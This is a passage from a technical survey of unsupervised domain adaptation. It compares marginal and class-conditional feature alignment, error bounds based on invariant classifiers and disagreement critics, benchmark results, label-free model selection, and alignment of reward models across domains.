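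The difference matters most when the invariant classifier is inaccurate. In the earlier example with two binary features, shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. If the two features err independently given the label, they disagree on 30% of source examples and 70% of target examples. The colour classifier's true target error is 0.90. Using the shape classifier to test it, we get a lower bound on that error of 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0 from the theorem and 0.45 from the simpler bound.

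Both bounds assume no label shift. Wu and colleagues suggest first correcting for differences in class proportions, using weights estimated with CIP. Another option is to replace ε_S(h_inv) in the simpler bound with h_inv's error rate on its worst class, because h_inv's target error cannot exceed that rate whatever the class proportions. If h_inv misclassifies 8% of positives and 2% of negatives, the lower bound in the first example becomes 0.42.

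The invariance assumption is harder to replace. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in every labelled source, CIP does not reject colour as a feature, and h_inv may rely on it. Testing the shape classifier against h_inv would then put the shape classifier's target error at 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 or more, when it is actually 0.25. A large disagreement shows that at least one classifier has failed, but identifying which one requires the invariance assumption.

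Wu and colleagues tried the test on classifiers trained with marginal alignment. In a simulation where the CIP classifier was about 80% accurate, the theorem's limit on target accuracy was valid but very loose. The limit was much tighter on rotated handwritten digits with a white bar in the corner, where the bar's correlation with the label reversed in the target. There the test showed that strong alignment penalties could make the network rely on the bar. The CIP classifier's accuracy averaged 99% in the sources and 89% in the target, so the assumption of equal errors held only roughly.

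When h_inv is inaccurate overall, one can apply the test only to inputs on which h_inv is confident. Suppose half the target inputs qualify, h_inv is wrong on 1% of them, and h disagrees with it on 60%. Then h is wrong on at least 59% of these inputs, and so on at least 29.5% of all target inputs. In the simulation, this restriction lowered the upper bound on accuracy to below 50% for some of the classifiers that had reversed the labels.

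This version holds for a subset of inputs if the invariant features alone determine the subset, as they do when it depends on h_inv's confidence. Wu and colleagues state it for any subset, which is too general. For example, on inputs where shape and colour agree, the shape classifier is wrong 3.6% of the time in the source and 75% in the target, although its overall error is the same in both domains.

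### A formal definition of label-flipping features

For a feature f(X) and a class y, let ρ_S and ρ_T be the correlations between f(X) and the indicator 1{Y=y} in the source and target. The feature is label-flipping if, for at least one class,

ρ_S(f(X), 1{Y=y}) × ρ_T(f(X), 1{Y=y}) < 0.

This extends the earlier definition to any number of classes. A binary feature whose correlation with the label falls from 0.8 to 0 is not label-flipping, although it becomes useless in the target domain.

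Wu and colleagues give an example with two balanced classes and three features. Within each class, the features are independent and normal with variance 1. The table lists the class means.

| Feature | Source, class 1 and class 2 | Target, class 1 and class 2 | Correlation with the label | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 0.71 in both | Conditionally invariant |
| X₂ | −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.71 in both | Shifted |
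| X₃ | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 0.71, then −0.71 | Label-flipping |

Marginal alignment rules out X₂, whose overall mean rises from 0 to 1, but allows both X₁ and X₃. Apart from multiples of X₁ and X₃, no linear combination of the three features has the same distribution in both domains. A classifier using either one has a source error of 16%, but its target error is 16% with X₁ and 84% with X₃. If the class means of X₃ were ±1.5 instead of ±1, its source error would be 7%, so training would select X₃ and the target error would be 93%.

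### Joint matching with invariant features

An invariant feature can also help during training, by standing in for the missing target label. In the example, the average of X₁X₃ is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. X₃ has the same distribution in both domains on its own, but not together with X₁. Wu and colleagues call marginal alignment *domain invariant projection* (DIP), and their *JointDIP* adds this comparison:

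1. Use CIP on several labelled sources to learn invariant features V.
2. Compute V for the inputs from one source and for the target inputs.
3. Train a new encoder and classifier on that source's labels, with a penalty on the distance between P_S(Z, V) and P_T(Z, V).

The new loss is therefore

ε_S(h) + λD(P_S(Z, V), P_T(Z, V)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. CDAN computes its substitute for the label from Z itself, whereas V carries information from the other sources.

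The disagreement test already implies a guarantee for JointDIP. If the joint distribution of Z and V matches, then h and h_inv disagree equally often in both domains. With no label shift, Theorem 12 becomes

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2ε_S(h_inv).

If an invariant classifier V is right 95% of the time, the target error can exceed the source error by at most 0.10. If V is right 75% of the time, the limit is 0.50, which a flexible encoder could reach. Suppose Z always equals the label in the source, so it agrees with V 75% of the time. In the target, Z could repeat all of V's mistakes and also be wrong on another 25% of examples, where V is right. Z and V would still agree 75% of the time, but Z would be wrong on half the target examples.

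Theorem 15 rules this out in a more restricted model. It assumes that the label causes the inputs through

X = f_m(Y) + noise,

where the class means f_m(y) may change between domains, but the noise is independent of the label and has the same distribution everywhere. All classes are equally common in both domains, the encoder is linear, and the distributions match exactly. The theorem has three parts:

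- **Marginal matching can permute the classes.** For some sources and targets, training selects a representation with P_S(Z|Y=y) = P_T(Z|Y=π(y)), where π is a reordering of the classes that moves at least two of them.
- **Joint matching with linear invariant features cannot.** If the mean of V differs between every pair of classes, the JointDIP representation satisfies class-conditional alignment. If it has at least as many dimensions as V, the target error is also no higher than that of the best classifier on V.
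- **Nonlinear invariant features can also work.** They must satisfy a condition on their averages and higher moments, which ensures that they distinguish the classes.

The proof of the first two parts relies on the common noise. A linear encoder turns each class into a copy of the same noise distribution, centred on the class mean, so P(Z) is an equal mixture of these copies. Two such mixtures can match only if they have the same set of centres, but a given centre may belong to different classes in the two domains. With joint matching, each centre also includes the class mean of V. These means differ between classes and stay the same across domains, so they determine which class each centre belongs to.

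The condition on nonlinear features excludes substitutes that are invariant but uninformative. In the three-feature example, X₁² has the same distribution in both classes, with an average of 2, so it cannot be used to detect that X₃ has flipped, but X₁³ can. With three classes in which X₁ has means of 1, 2 and 3, X₁² satisfies the condition because its averages are 2, 5 and 10.

JointDIP can also use features that CIP discards. Suppose a fourth feature behaves exactly like X₁ in the chosen source and the target, but shifts in another source. CIP would discard it and use X₁ alone, for a target error of 16%. JointDIP can use both, which reduces the error to 8%.

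The method relies on the assumptions behind V, so if CIP has mistakenly selected X₃ as the invariant feature, joint matching will accept X₃ and reject X₁. If the class proportions differ between domains and V has two informative classes, P(V) also differs, so no encoder can match P(Z, V). Wu and colleagues therefore propose a version that first reweights the source by the estimated class weights.

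### Error bounds from a worst-case critic

The disagreement test needs several labelled sources to find h_inv. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, need only one, because they make a different assumption. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers as

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′).

If a single function y* gives the correct label in both domains, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. Since y* is unknown on the target, they train a *critic* h′ to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. The critic is a linear classifier on features learned from the source, or on the raw class scores that h outputs. Their assumption is that the true labels produce no larger a discrepancy than the critic does:

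Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

With n_S source and n_T target examples, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)),

where the hats denote estimates from held-out samples. The proof substitutes the assumption into the identity and then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. For example, suppose h has a source error of 0.03, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 40% of the target. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.03, so the bound is 0.03 + 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.44.

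This bound is tighter than the classic one because it fixes h, and it replaces λ with the assumption about y*. The bound does not require equal class proportions. But apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, so checking it requires target labels. They defend the assumption by arguing that the true labelling is probably simple and is not chosen to make h fail.

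A high upper bound shows only that a simple labelling exists under which h would fail, whereas a high value of Wu and colleagues' lower bound shows that h has failed, if that bound's premises hold. In Johansson and colleagues' square, classifiers based on the horizontal and vertical coordinates both predict the source labels perfectly but always disagree in the target. Each can serve as the other's critic, so both have an error bound of 1, although one of them makes no target errors.

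If the critic receives only an aligned representation, the bound can instead fall below the true error. Suppose the encoder keeps only the horizontal coordinate, which has the same distribution in both domains. Every critic then disagrees with h equally often in both, so the bound is 0 before adding the sampling term, while the true error is 1. Rosenfeld and Garg explain why adversarial training tends to cause this. Given equally many examples from each domain, a discriminator that checks whether h and h′ agree can identify the domain with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If no discriminator exceeds 55% accuracy, every critic's discrepancy is at most 0.10, whatever the true error.

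They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with five training methods, including DANN and CDAN. The table compares the bound with two methods that predict the target error from the classifier's confidence. "Covered" is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the predicted one, and "gap" is the average absolute difference between the two errors.

| Method | Covered, other training | Covered, DANN and CDAN | Gap, other training | Gap, DANN and CDAN |
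|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 2% | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% | 18% | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Critic on class scores | 99% | 75% | 0.150 | 0.094 |
| Critic on all features | 100% | 100% | 0.281 | 0.192 |

The confidence methods were closer on average but usually underestimated the error. When the critic used class scores, its bound failed in a quarter of the DANN and CDAN cases, as the theory predicts. Giving the critic all the features removed those failures but made the bound much looser. Part of the looseness comes from small samples. Some targets had as few as 68 test examples, which makes the sampling term at least 0.18.

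The bound also depends on finding a good critic. Counting disagreements does not give a smooth loss, so training uses a substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the existing substitutes can select the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The best unrestricted critic disagrees with h wherever an input is more likely in the target than in the source. But with ten classes, the loss they attribute to Rosenfeld and Garg favours agreement until the input is 1.8 times as likely in the target. Where the domains overlap, this can make the discrepancy, and therefore the error bound, too small. Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss is consistent and gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

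### What a few target labels add

A few target labels can resolve questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. In the shape and colour example, the shape classifier has a target error of 25% and the colour classifier has one of 90%. On five randomly chosen labelled target examples, the shape classifier gets more right than the colour classifier 98% of the time.

Learning a new model takes many more labels, unless most of the old one remains useful. Ha and Chen study this in linear models where the label causes the inputs:

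X = BX + bY + noise.

The matrix B describes how the inputs affect one another, and the vector b describes how the label affects them. One application is estimating a chemical's concentration from its near-infrared spectrum, where the concentration produces the spectrum.

A small change in such a mechanism can alter many of the predictor's coefficients. Suppose there are three inputs, B is zero, and the label and noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. The best linear predictor then has coefficients b/(1 + ‖b‖²).

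| | Effects of the label, b | Prediction coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Target | 3, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.083, 0.083 |

Only the label's effect on the first input has changed, but that input's coefficient stays the same and the other two fall by two thirds. A method that assumes only a few coefficients change would do badly here, especially with many inputs. But the target coefficients are one third of the source coefficients, plus a correction to the first. If we know which effect changed, we need to estimate only the scaling factor and the correction, however many inputs there are.

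Unlabelled target data help to find the change, because the covariance between the first two inputs rises from 1 to 3 while the covariance between the second and third stays at 1. But reversing the sign of every effect would not change the input distribution, so only labels can rule out such a reversal.

Ha and Chen generalize this idea. Source data and unlabelled target data identify the structure that the domains share, and the target labels estimate a low-dimensional correction. A simple version starts from coefficients β₀ and fits

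β = β₀ + Uγ,

where the columns of U are the directions in which the coefficients may have changed. The target labels determine only γ. For ordinary least squares with r free coefficients and n labels, the average excess squared error is roughly r/n times the noise variance. Keeping it to 5% of the noise variance takes about 20,000 labels to estimate 1,000 coefficients from scratch, but only about 100 to estimate a correction with 5. If U omits a direction that matters, however, more labels will not remove the resulting error.

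Ha and Chen consider three kinds of shift: *confounded additive* shifts, *sparse connectivity* shifts, which change a few of the links in B, and *anticausal weight* shifts, which change b. Their methods for these shifts start from marginal alignment, ordinary regression on the source, and CIP, respectively, and then fine-tune with target labels. For each kind of shift, they prove upper and lower bounds on the excess target error. The number of target labels needed grows with the dimension of the shift, not with the number of inputs, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The theory covers linear predictors with squared error, and they leave other losses, including those for classification, to future work.

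In practice, the kind of shift is often unknown. Ha and Chen's *Multi-Adaptive-Start Fine-Tuning* (MASFT) therefore fine-tunes from several starting points and chooses among the results using a small labelled validation set from the target. The statistical penalty for considering more candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number.

A standard argument for classification shows why. With k candidates and n validation labels, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen classifier's error exceeds the best candidate's by at most

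2√(log(2k/δ) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence, going from 3 candidates to 30 requires only about 1.5 times as many labels for the same guarantee. But if every candidate matches the wrong classes, we can only use the validation set to choose the least bad one.

Target labels can also bound a finished classifier's target error without any assumption about the shift. If the classifier correctly labels all of 20 randomly chosen target examples that were not used to train or select it, its target error is below 14% with 95% confidence. If it correctly labels all of 100 such examples, the bound falls to 3%.

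## What experiments show about the two kinds of alignment

Wu and colleagues compared marginal and class-conditional alignment on simulated data. They controlled how the target differed from the sources, so readers can trace each result to an assumption that holds or fails. They also tested the methods on images with artificial and natural shifts.

### Simulations with a known shift

In each simulation, a binary label causes normally distributed features, and a linear model learns from 1,000 examples per domain. DIP aligns the marginals of one source and the target, and CIP aligns the class-conditional distributions of all the sources. The reweighted versions use class weights estimated with CIP. The table gives the average target accuracy over ten datasets.

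| Method | Mean shift | Mean shift, new class proportions | Mean shift, flipping features | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, no alignment | 56.1% | 57.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| DIP | 87.6% | 62.0% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
| Reweighted DIP | 54.3% | 92.1% | 37.2% | 64.2% |
| CIP | 55.9% | 75.7% | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| Reweighted CIP | 54.0% | 90.4% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| JointDIP | 86.8% | 70.6% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
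| Reweighted JointDIP | 68.0% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Trained on target labels | 89.0% | 92.9% | 97.9% | 96.9% |

In the mean-shift experiment, all ten features shift, each by the same amount in both classes, and the classes are equally common. Matching the marginals therefore also matches the class-conditional distributions. A linear feature has the same mean in the source and the target if it does not vary along the direction of the shift. This requirement excludes only one of ten directions, and the best classifier on the other nine is about 88% accurate, close to DIP's result.

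CIP fails because the sources do not cover the target's shift. The three sources differ slightly in two directions, while every target feature moves up or down by ten times the gap between the class means. CIP is not trained to ignore the direction of that move, so it usually gives most target examples the same label. Reweighting then makes DIP fail too, because the class weights come from CIP's predictions.

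Wu and colleagues say this simulation has no conditionally invariant components. By their own definition it does have some, because any combination of features that none of the shifts affect is conditionally invariant. But we cannot identify these combinations from the source data alone.

In the experiment with new class proportions, six features shift and three are conditionally invariant. The share of positives falls from 50% in the eleven sources to 10% in the target. If DIP labels half of the target positive, as in the source, it can be right on at most 60% of examples. Its accuracy is 62.0%, close to this limit.

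CIP's assumption holds, and its accuracy is almost exactly the 75.6% that the best balanced classifier achieves on the three invariant features. Reweighting raises the accuracy to 90.4%, but labelling every target example negative would score 90%. The reweighted classifier is only 50.3% accurate on the balanced sources, which suggests that it labels almost every example negative. Reweighted DIP does slightly better because it can also use the features that shift.

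**Flipping features.** Six features predict the label almost perfectly, but their correlation with it is positive in half of the domains and negative in the other half. DIP gives these features large coefficients and does worse than chance because the correlation has opposite signs in its source domain and the target. CIP relies on the six invariant features, which allow at most 82.1% accuracy. JointDIP scores higher because it also uses the features whose means shift.

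Models trained on all eleven sources could also avoid the flipping features without class-conditional alignment. A version of DIP trained this way reached 82.0%, as good as CIP, and ordinary training on the same sources reached 75.3%. Much of the protection therefore came from having labeled data from sources in which these features relate differently to the label.

Another simulation tested how many sources CIP needs. Five features are invariant and five shift, so the theory requires at least six sources for a linear model. Target accuracy was 50.6% with two sources, 63.4% with five, 72.2% with six and 78.6% with seven. A two-layer network needed more sources, reaching 63.8% with eight, 76.4% with 16 and 78.4% with 32, which covered every combination of shifts used in the sources.

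### Images with artificial shifts

On MNIST, the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits were rotated by −15 to 45 degrees in the five sources and by 60 degrees in the target. In some tests, a white bar in the corner served as a label-flipping feature. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize smiles. Wu and colleagues varied how strongly smiling correlated with whether the photograph was in colour and whether the mouth was open. The open mouth was a label-flipping feature between DIP's source and the target.

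| Task | One source, no alignment | DIP | All sources, no alignment | CIP | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 96.9% | 97.5% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| Rotated digits with bar | 87.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| Smiles, both correlations change sign | 77.7% | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.6% | 87.3% |
| Smiles, mouth correlation weaker | 90.3% | 90.6% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Smiles, colour correlation always positive | 77.7% | 82.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 88.7% |

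CIP and DIP differ in accuracy by up to 8 points in this table, but they also learn from different sources. Compared with ordinary training on each method's own sources, CIP changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, while DIP raised it by 0.3 to 4.3 points. DIP's single source was deliberately similar to the target in rotation or colour, which helps explain why DIP often beat CIP. JointDIP had the clearest advantage where the mouth feature flipped and colour was useful in the chosen source but unstable across the others.

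Wu and colleagues also changed the share of smiling faces from 50% in the sources to 25% or 75% in the target, without a flipping feature. Reweighting raised DIP's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points and CIP's by 0.9 to 2.0. Exact marginal alignment would have forced DIP's source and target errors to sum to at least 25 points, but in one of these tests they summed to about 12, so the alignment penalty had left a gap between the marginals.

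### Tumours and drawings

Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital that supplied no training labels. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on this dataset, and Wu and colleagues later added their own. The table combines the two sets of results. Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of training images to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue.

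| Method | Colour augmentation | Unlabelled target images | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | No | None | 70.8% |
| CIP | No | None | 71.1% |
| No alignment | Yes | None | 82.0% |
| DANN | Yes | 600,000 others | 68.4% |
| CORAL | Yes | 600,000 others | 77.9% |
| DIP | Yes | 600,000 others | 81.2% |
| JointDIP | Yes | 600,000 others | 82.7% |
| DIP | Yes | 85,000 test images | 88.7% |
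| JointDIP | Yes | 85,000 test images | 91.9% |

Wu and colleagues compare their methods with ordinary training without augmentation, which scores 70.3%. DIP scores about 11 points higher, but augmentation alone produces a gain of that size. With the separate set of 600,000 unlabelled images, neither DIP nor JointDIP clearly beat augmented training. The 1.5-point difference between DIP and JointDIP is also small compared with the standard deviations across runs, which were 8.2 and 5.2 points.

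Aligning with the test images, without their labels, helped much more than aligning with the 600,000 other images. One likely reason is that the other images are mostly of normal tissue, while the test images are balanced between the classes. The two sets also come from different slides, so they may differ in other ways. A hospital could align a model with the images it wants to classify, but it could not balance them without knowing their labels.

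The DomainNet task was to tell furniture from mammals in photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of images. Each of six styles served as the target in turn, with balanced classes. Average accuracy was just over 80% for both ordinary training and CIP, and 82.6% for both DIP and JointDIP. Almost all of DIP's gain came from infographics, where its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 75.9% but varied widely between runs. JointDIP gained mainly on paintings and quick drawings.

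### Benchmarks by other researchers

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine existing methods on seven image datasets, using the same networks, augmentation and search procedure for every method. Such a comparison is useful because researchers who propose a method also choose its tests and competitors. Their benchmark, DomainBed, tests domain generalization, so the methods could align only the labelled sources. C-DANN, a class-conditional version of DANN, matches P(Z|Y) across the sources. The table gives average target accuracy under three ways of choosing the training settings.

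| Method | Validation data from the sources | Each source held out in turn | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and class-conditional alignment did no better than marginal alignment. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four standard datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that larger networks, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and note that the same changes might improve some of the competing methods.

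These results do not contradict the theory of class-conditional alignment, because most of the datasets have only three to five sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether we should expect a model trained on photographs to recognize cartoons.

Sagawa and colleagues gave the methods unlabelled data as well and chose tasks that resemble real deployments. They compared ordinary training with CORAL and DANN on six datasets. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between rows.

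| Task | Measure | No alignment | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera sites | Macro-F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Land use from satellites | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| Wealth from satellites | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Activity of new molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
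| Sentiment of new reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Neither DANN nor CORAL had a higher average score than ordinary training on any of the six tasks, though some differences are within the variation between runs. Poor implementation is unlikely to explain DANN's results, since the same code outperformed ordinary training on a transfer from photographs to sketches. CORAL did not outperform ordinary training on that transfer either. For the camera sites, the unlabelled images came from sites other than the target sites.

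Unlabelled data helped in other ways. SwAV, which learns general features from unlabelled images before training on source labels, reached 91.4% on the tumour task. Noisy Student, which uses self-training with strong augmentation, reached 86.7%. But such gains appeared on only two of the eight datasets in the full benchmark. On land use, training with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images reached 58.7, compared with 37.8 for the best method without those labels.

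### When class proportions change

Most adaptation benchmarks have similar class proportions across domains, which favours marginal alignment. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) therefore took 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and resampled the targets to change their class proportions. They tested 13 methods on the resulting 560 pairs, training more than 30,000 models.

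When class proportions changed little or not at all, many adaptation methods beat training on the source alone. When the proportions changed severely, most methods, including DANN and CDAN, did worse than source-only training. This affected self-training and methods that adjust a finished model, as well as methods that align distributions. Importance-weighted DANN, which had beaten DANN on all 100 digit tasks in an earlier study, beat it here too but often did worse than source-only training.

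Garg and colleagues found that two simple corrections helped more:

1. Before each pass through the data, balance the source classes using the true labels and the target classes using the model's predictions.
2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions, multiply each predicted probability by the estimated share of that class, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

The first correction reduces the difference in class proportions that alignment would otherwise try to remove, and the second restores the right decision rule for the original target.

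The corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. Both corrections depend on the model's predictions, so they cannot repair a model that has reversed the classes. No adaptation method was best on every type of data. With the corrections, FixMatch, a self-training method, did best on images, and CDAN did best on tabular data. On text, training on the source data alone and applying the second correction did best.

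### Choosing a model without target labels

Adaptation methods have settings such as the strength of the alignment penalty and when to stop training. Many published results on unsupervised adaptation come from settings chosen with target labels, even though the problem assumes that none are available. These results show what a method can achieve with the best settings, which is not what a user without target labels should expect.

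On Colored MNIST, IRM appears to be much better than ordinary training or no better at all, depending on how one chooses the settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them with source data in DomainBed, IRM's accuracy was 51.8% and ordinary training's was 52.0%. With target labels, the accuracies were 70.2% and 58.5%. They allowed each method only 20 checks against the target labels and no early stopping, so unlimited access to those labels could make the difference larger.

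Using target labels to choose among runs can raise the reported accuracy substantially, even if the settings being compared make no difference. On Camelyon17, the accuracy of ordinary training with augmentation had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs. If the accuracies of 20 runs were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the best would be about 14 points above the average. Selecting with target labels would find that run, but selecting by source accuracy might not.

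Wu and colleagues used 10% of the target labels to choose settings in all their experiments except Camelyon17, which has a separate validation hospital. That is 100 labels for each simulated dataset and about 2,000 for each CelebA dataset. They used the same settings for all ten versions of a dataset, which limited how much the labels helped. When they chose settings separately for each version of the simulation with flipping features, the accuracy of DIP with an MMD penalty rose from 63.3% to 77.5%. The search also covered 25 combinations of penalty strengths for JointDIP, five for DIP, and none for ordinary training.

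Garg and colleagues used source data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Using target accuracy to decide when to stop would have raised their results by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data. Sagawa and colleagues made these choices with labelled data from a third set of domains, such as another hospital, which is realistic if such data exist.

Several scoring rules try to replace target labels. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, tested such rules on 20 classical adaptation methods and three deep ones, across images, text, tables and biomedical signals. Three of them are:

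- **Importance weighting** measures accuracy on source examples, with more weight on those that resemble the target.
- **Prediction entropy** favours models that make confident predictions on the target.
- **Circular validation** adapts a model to the target and predicts labels there. It then treats these predictions as true labels, adapts back to the source, and checks the result against the real source labels.

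Importance-weighted source error, the confidence of target predictions, and circular validation can all give a perfect score to the encoder that reversed the labels of the shifted intervals. The source classifier makes no errors on the source data, and importance weighting on the representation changes nothing because the marginals match. The classifier's target predictions can also be fully confident. In circular validation, a model trained on the reversed target predictions gives the right labels when applied back to the source data.

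Lalou and colleagues found a clear gap between these rules and selection with target labels. They also concluded that many papers overestimate performance by not validating their methods properly.

### Pretrained encoders as a common reference

Some recent methods use a large pretrained encoder as a reference instead of matching the source and target directly. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a detector to give each image patch features similar to those of DINOv2, a frozen encoder trained on unlabelled images. The loss applies to source and target images separately.

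Aligning the detector's features with those of a frozen DINOv2 encoder avoids two problems of marginal alignment. The domains need not contain the same mix of objects, and the encoder determines where each target image should lie in feature space, so training cannot freely match the target's cars to the source's buses. But if DINOv2 represents the same object differently in the two domains, the detector will tend to copy that difference. The method brought the features of the two domains closer and improved the separation of rare classes.

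How much such a reference helps depends on how good the model already is. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) studies pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes, with video-game images as the source and real photographs as the target. Aligning features with DINO-based class prototypes helped DeepLabV2, an older convolutional network, more than the newer DAFormer. The full method, which also refines pseudo-labels, gave smaller gains when added to better adaptation methods. This is consistent with the mixed results of DANN and MMD on frozen text encoders, where alignment helped a weak encoder most.

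### Reward models for language models

Marginal alignment has also been applied to *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and help developers train it on human preferences. People may have compared many responses in English but few in Korean. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled responses from another. Their method, DIAL, adds two small output networks to a language model with about two billion parameters:

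1. A critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target representations.
2. A reward head scores each response and learns to give the preferred response in each source pair a higher score.
3. The language model learns to reduce both the distance and the error on source preferences.

The results in the table are averages over languages, topics or samples. The first three rows give accuracy at picking the preferred response, and the last gives the rank correlation with essay scores.

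| Transfer | Source preferences only | Source preferences and target text prediction | DIAL | Target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to informal posts | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well across languages as a model trained on target preferences. On essays, it helped no more than training the model to predict target text, and most of the gap to a model trained on target preferences remained.

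The first two transfers suit marginal alignment. Wu and Choudhury translated English posts to make the foreign-language data and rewrote informal posts to make the formal data, so the task and the preferences stayed essentially the same. Each comparison also contains one preferred and one rejected response, so the two classes are equally common. The source and target in the ten-example test come from the same distribution, so there is no real shift to correct. Only the essays involve a substantially different task.

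Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. If the reward model's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

ε_T ≤ ε_S + (K/2) W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains and ε is a smooth version of the error on preferences. They assume that one true reward function applies in both domains, but the bound can fail even then. Suppose responses are points on a line. In the source, people compare 0 with 1 and prefer 1. In the target, they compare 0.01 with 1.01 and prefer 0.01. A single reward function can produce both preferences, and W is 0.01. A reward model that scores each response at ten times its position has almost no source error, so the bound is about 0.05, but its target error is almost 1.

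The missing assumption is that nearby responses have the same order of preference in both domains. If people prefer detailed answers to legal questions but short ones in casual conversation, an encoder could match the distribution of lengths across the two domains and still leave the preferences reversed. None of the four tests includes a known reversal like this.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation for a related problem, training a strong reward model on a weaker model's labels. The researchers train on one preference dataset and test on others with different prompts, response styles or artefacts. They use no target examples to train the weak model, produce its labels or tune the reward model, so the target score measures transfer from the source alone.
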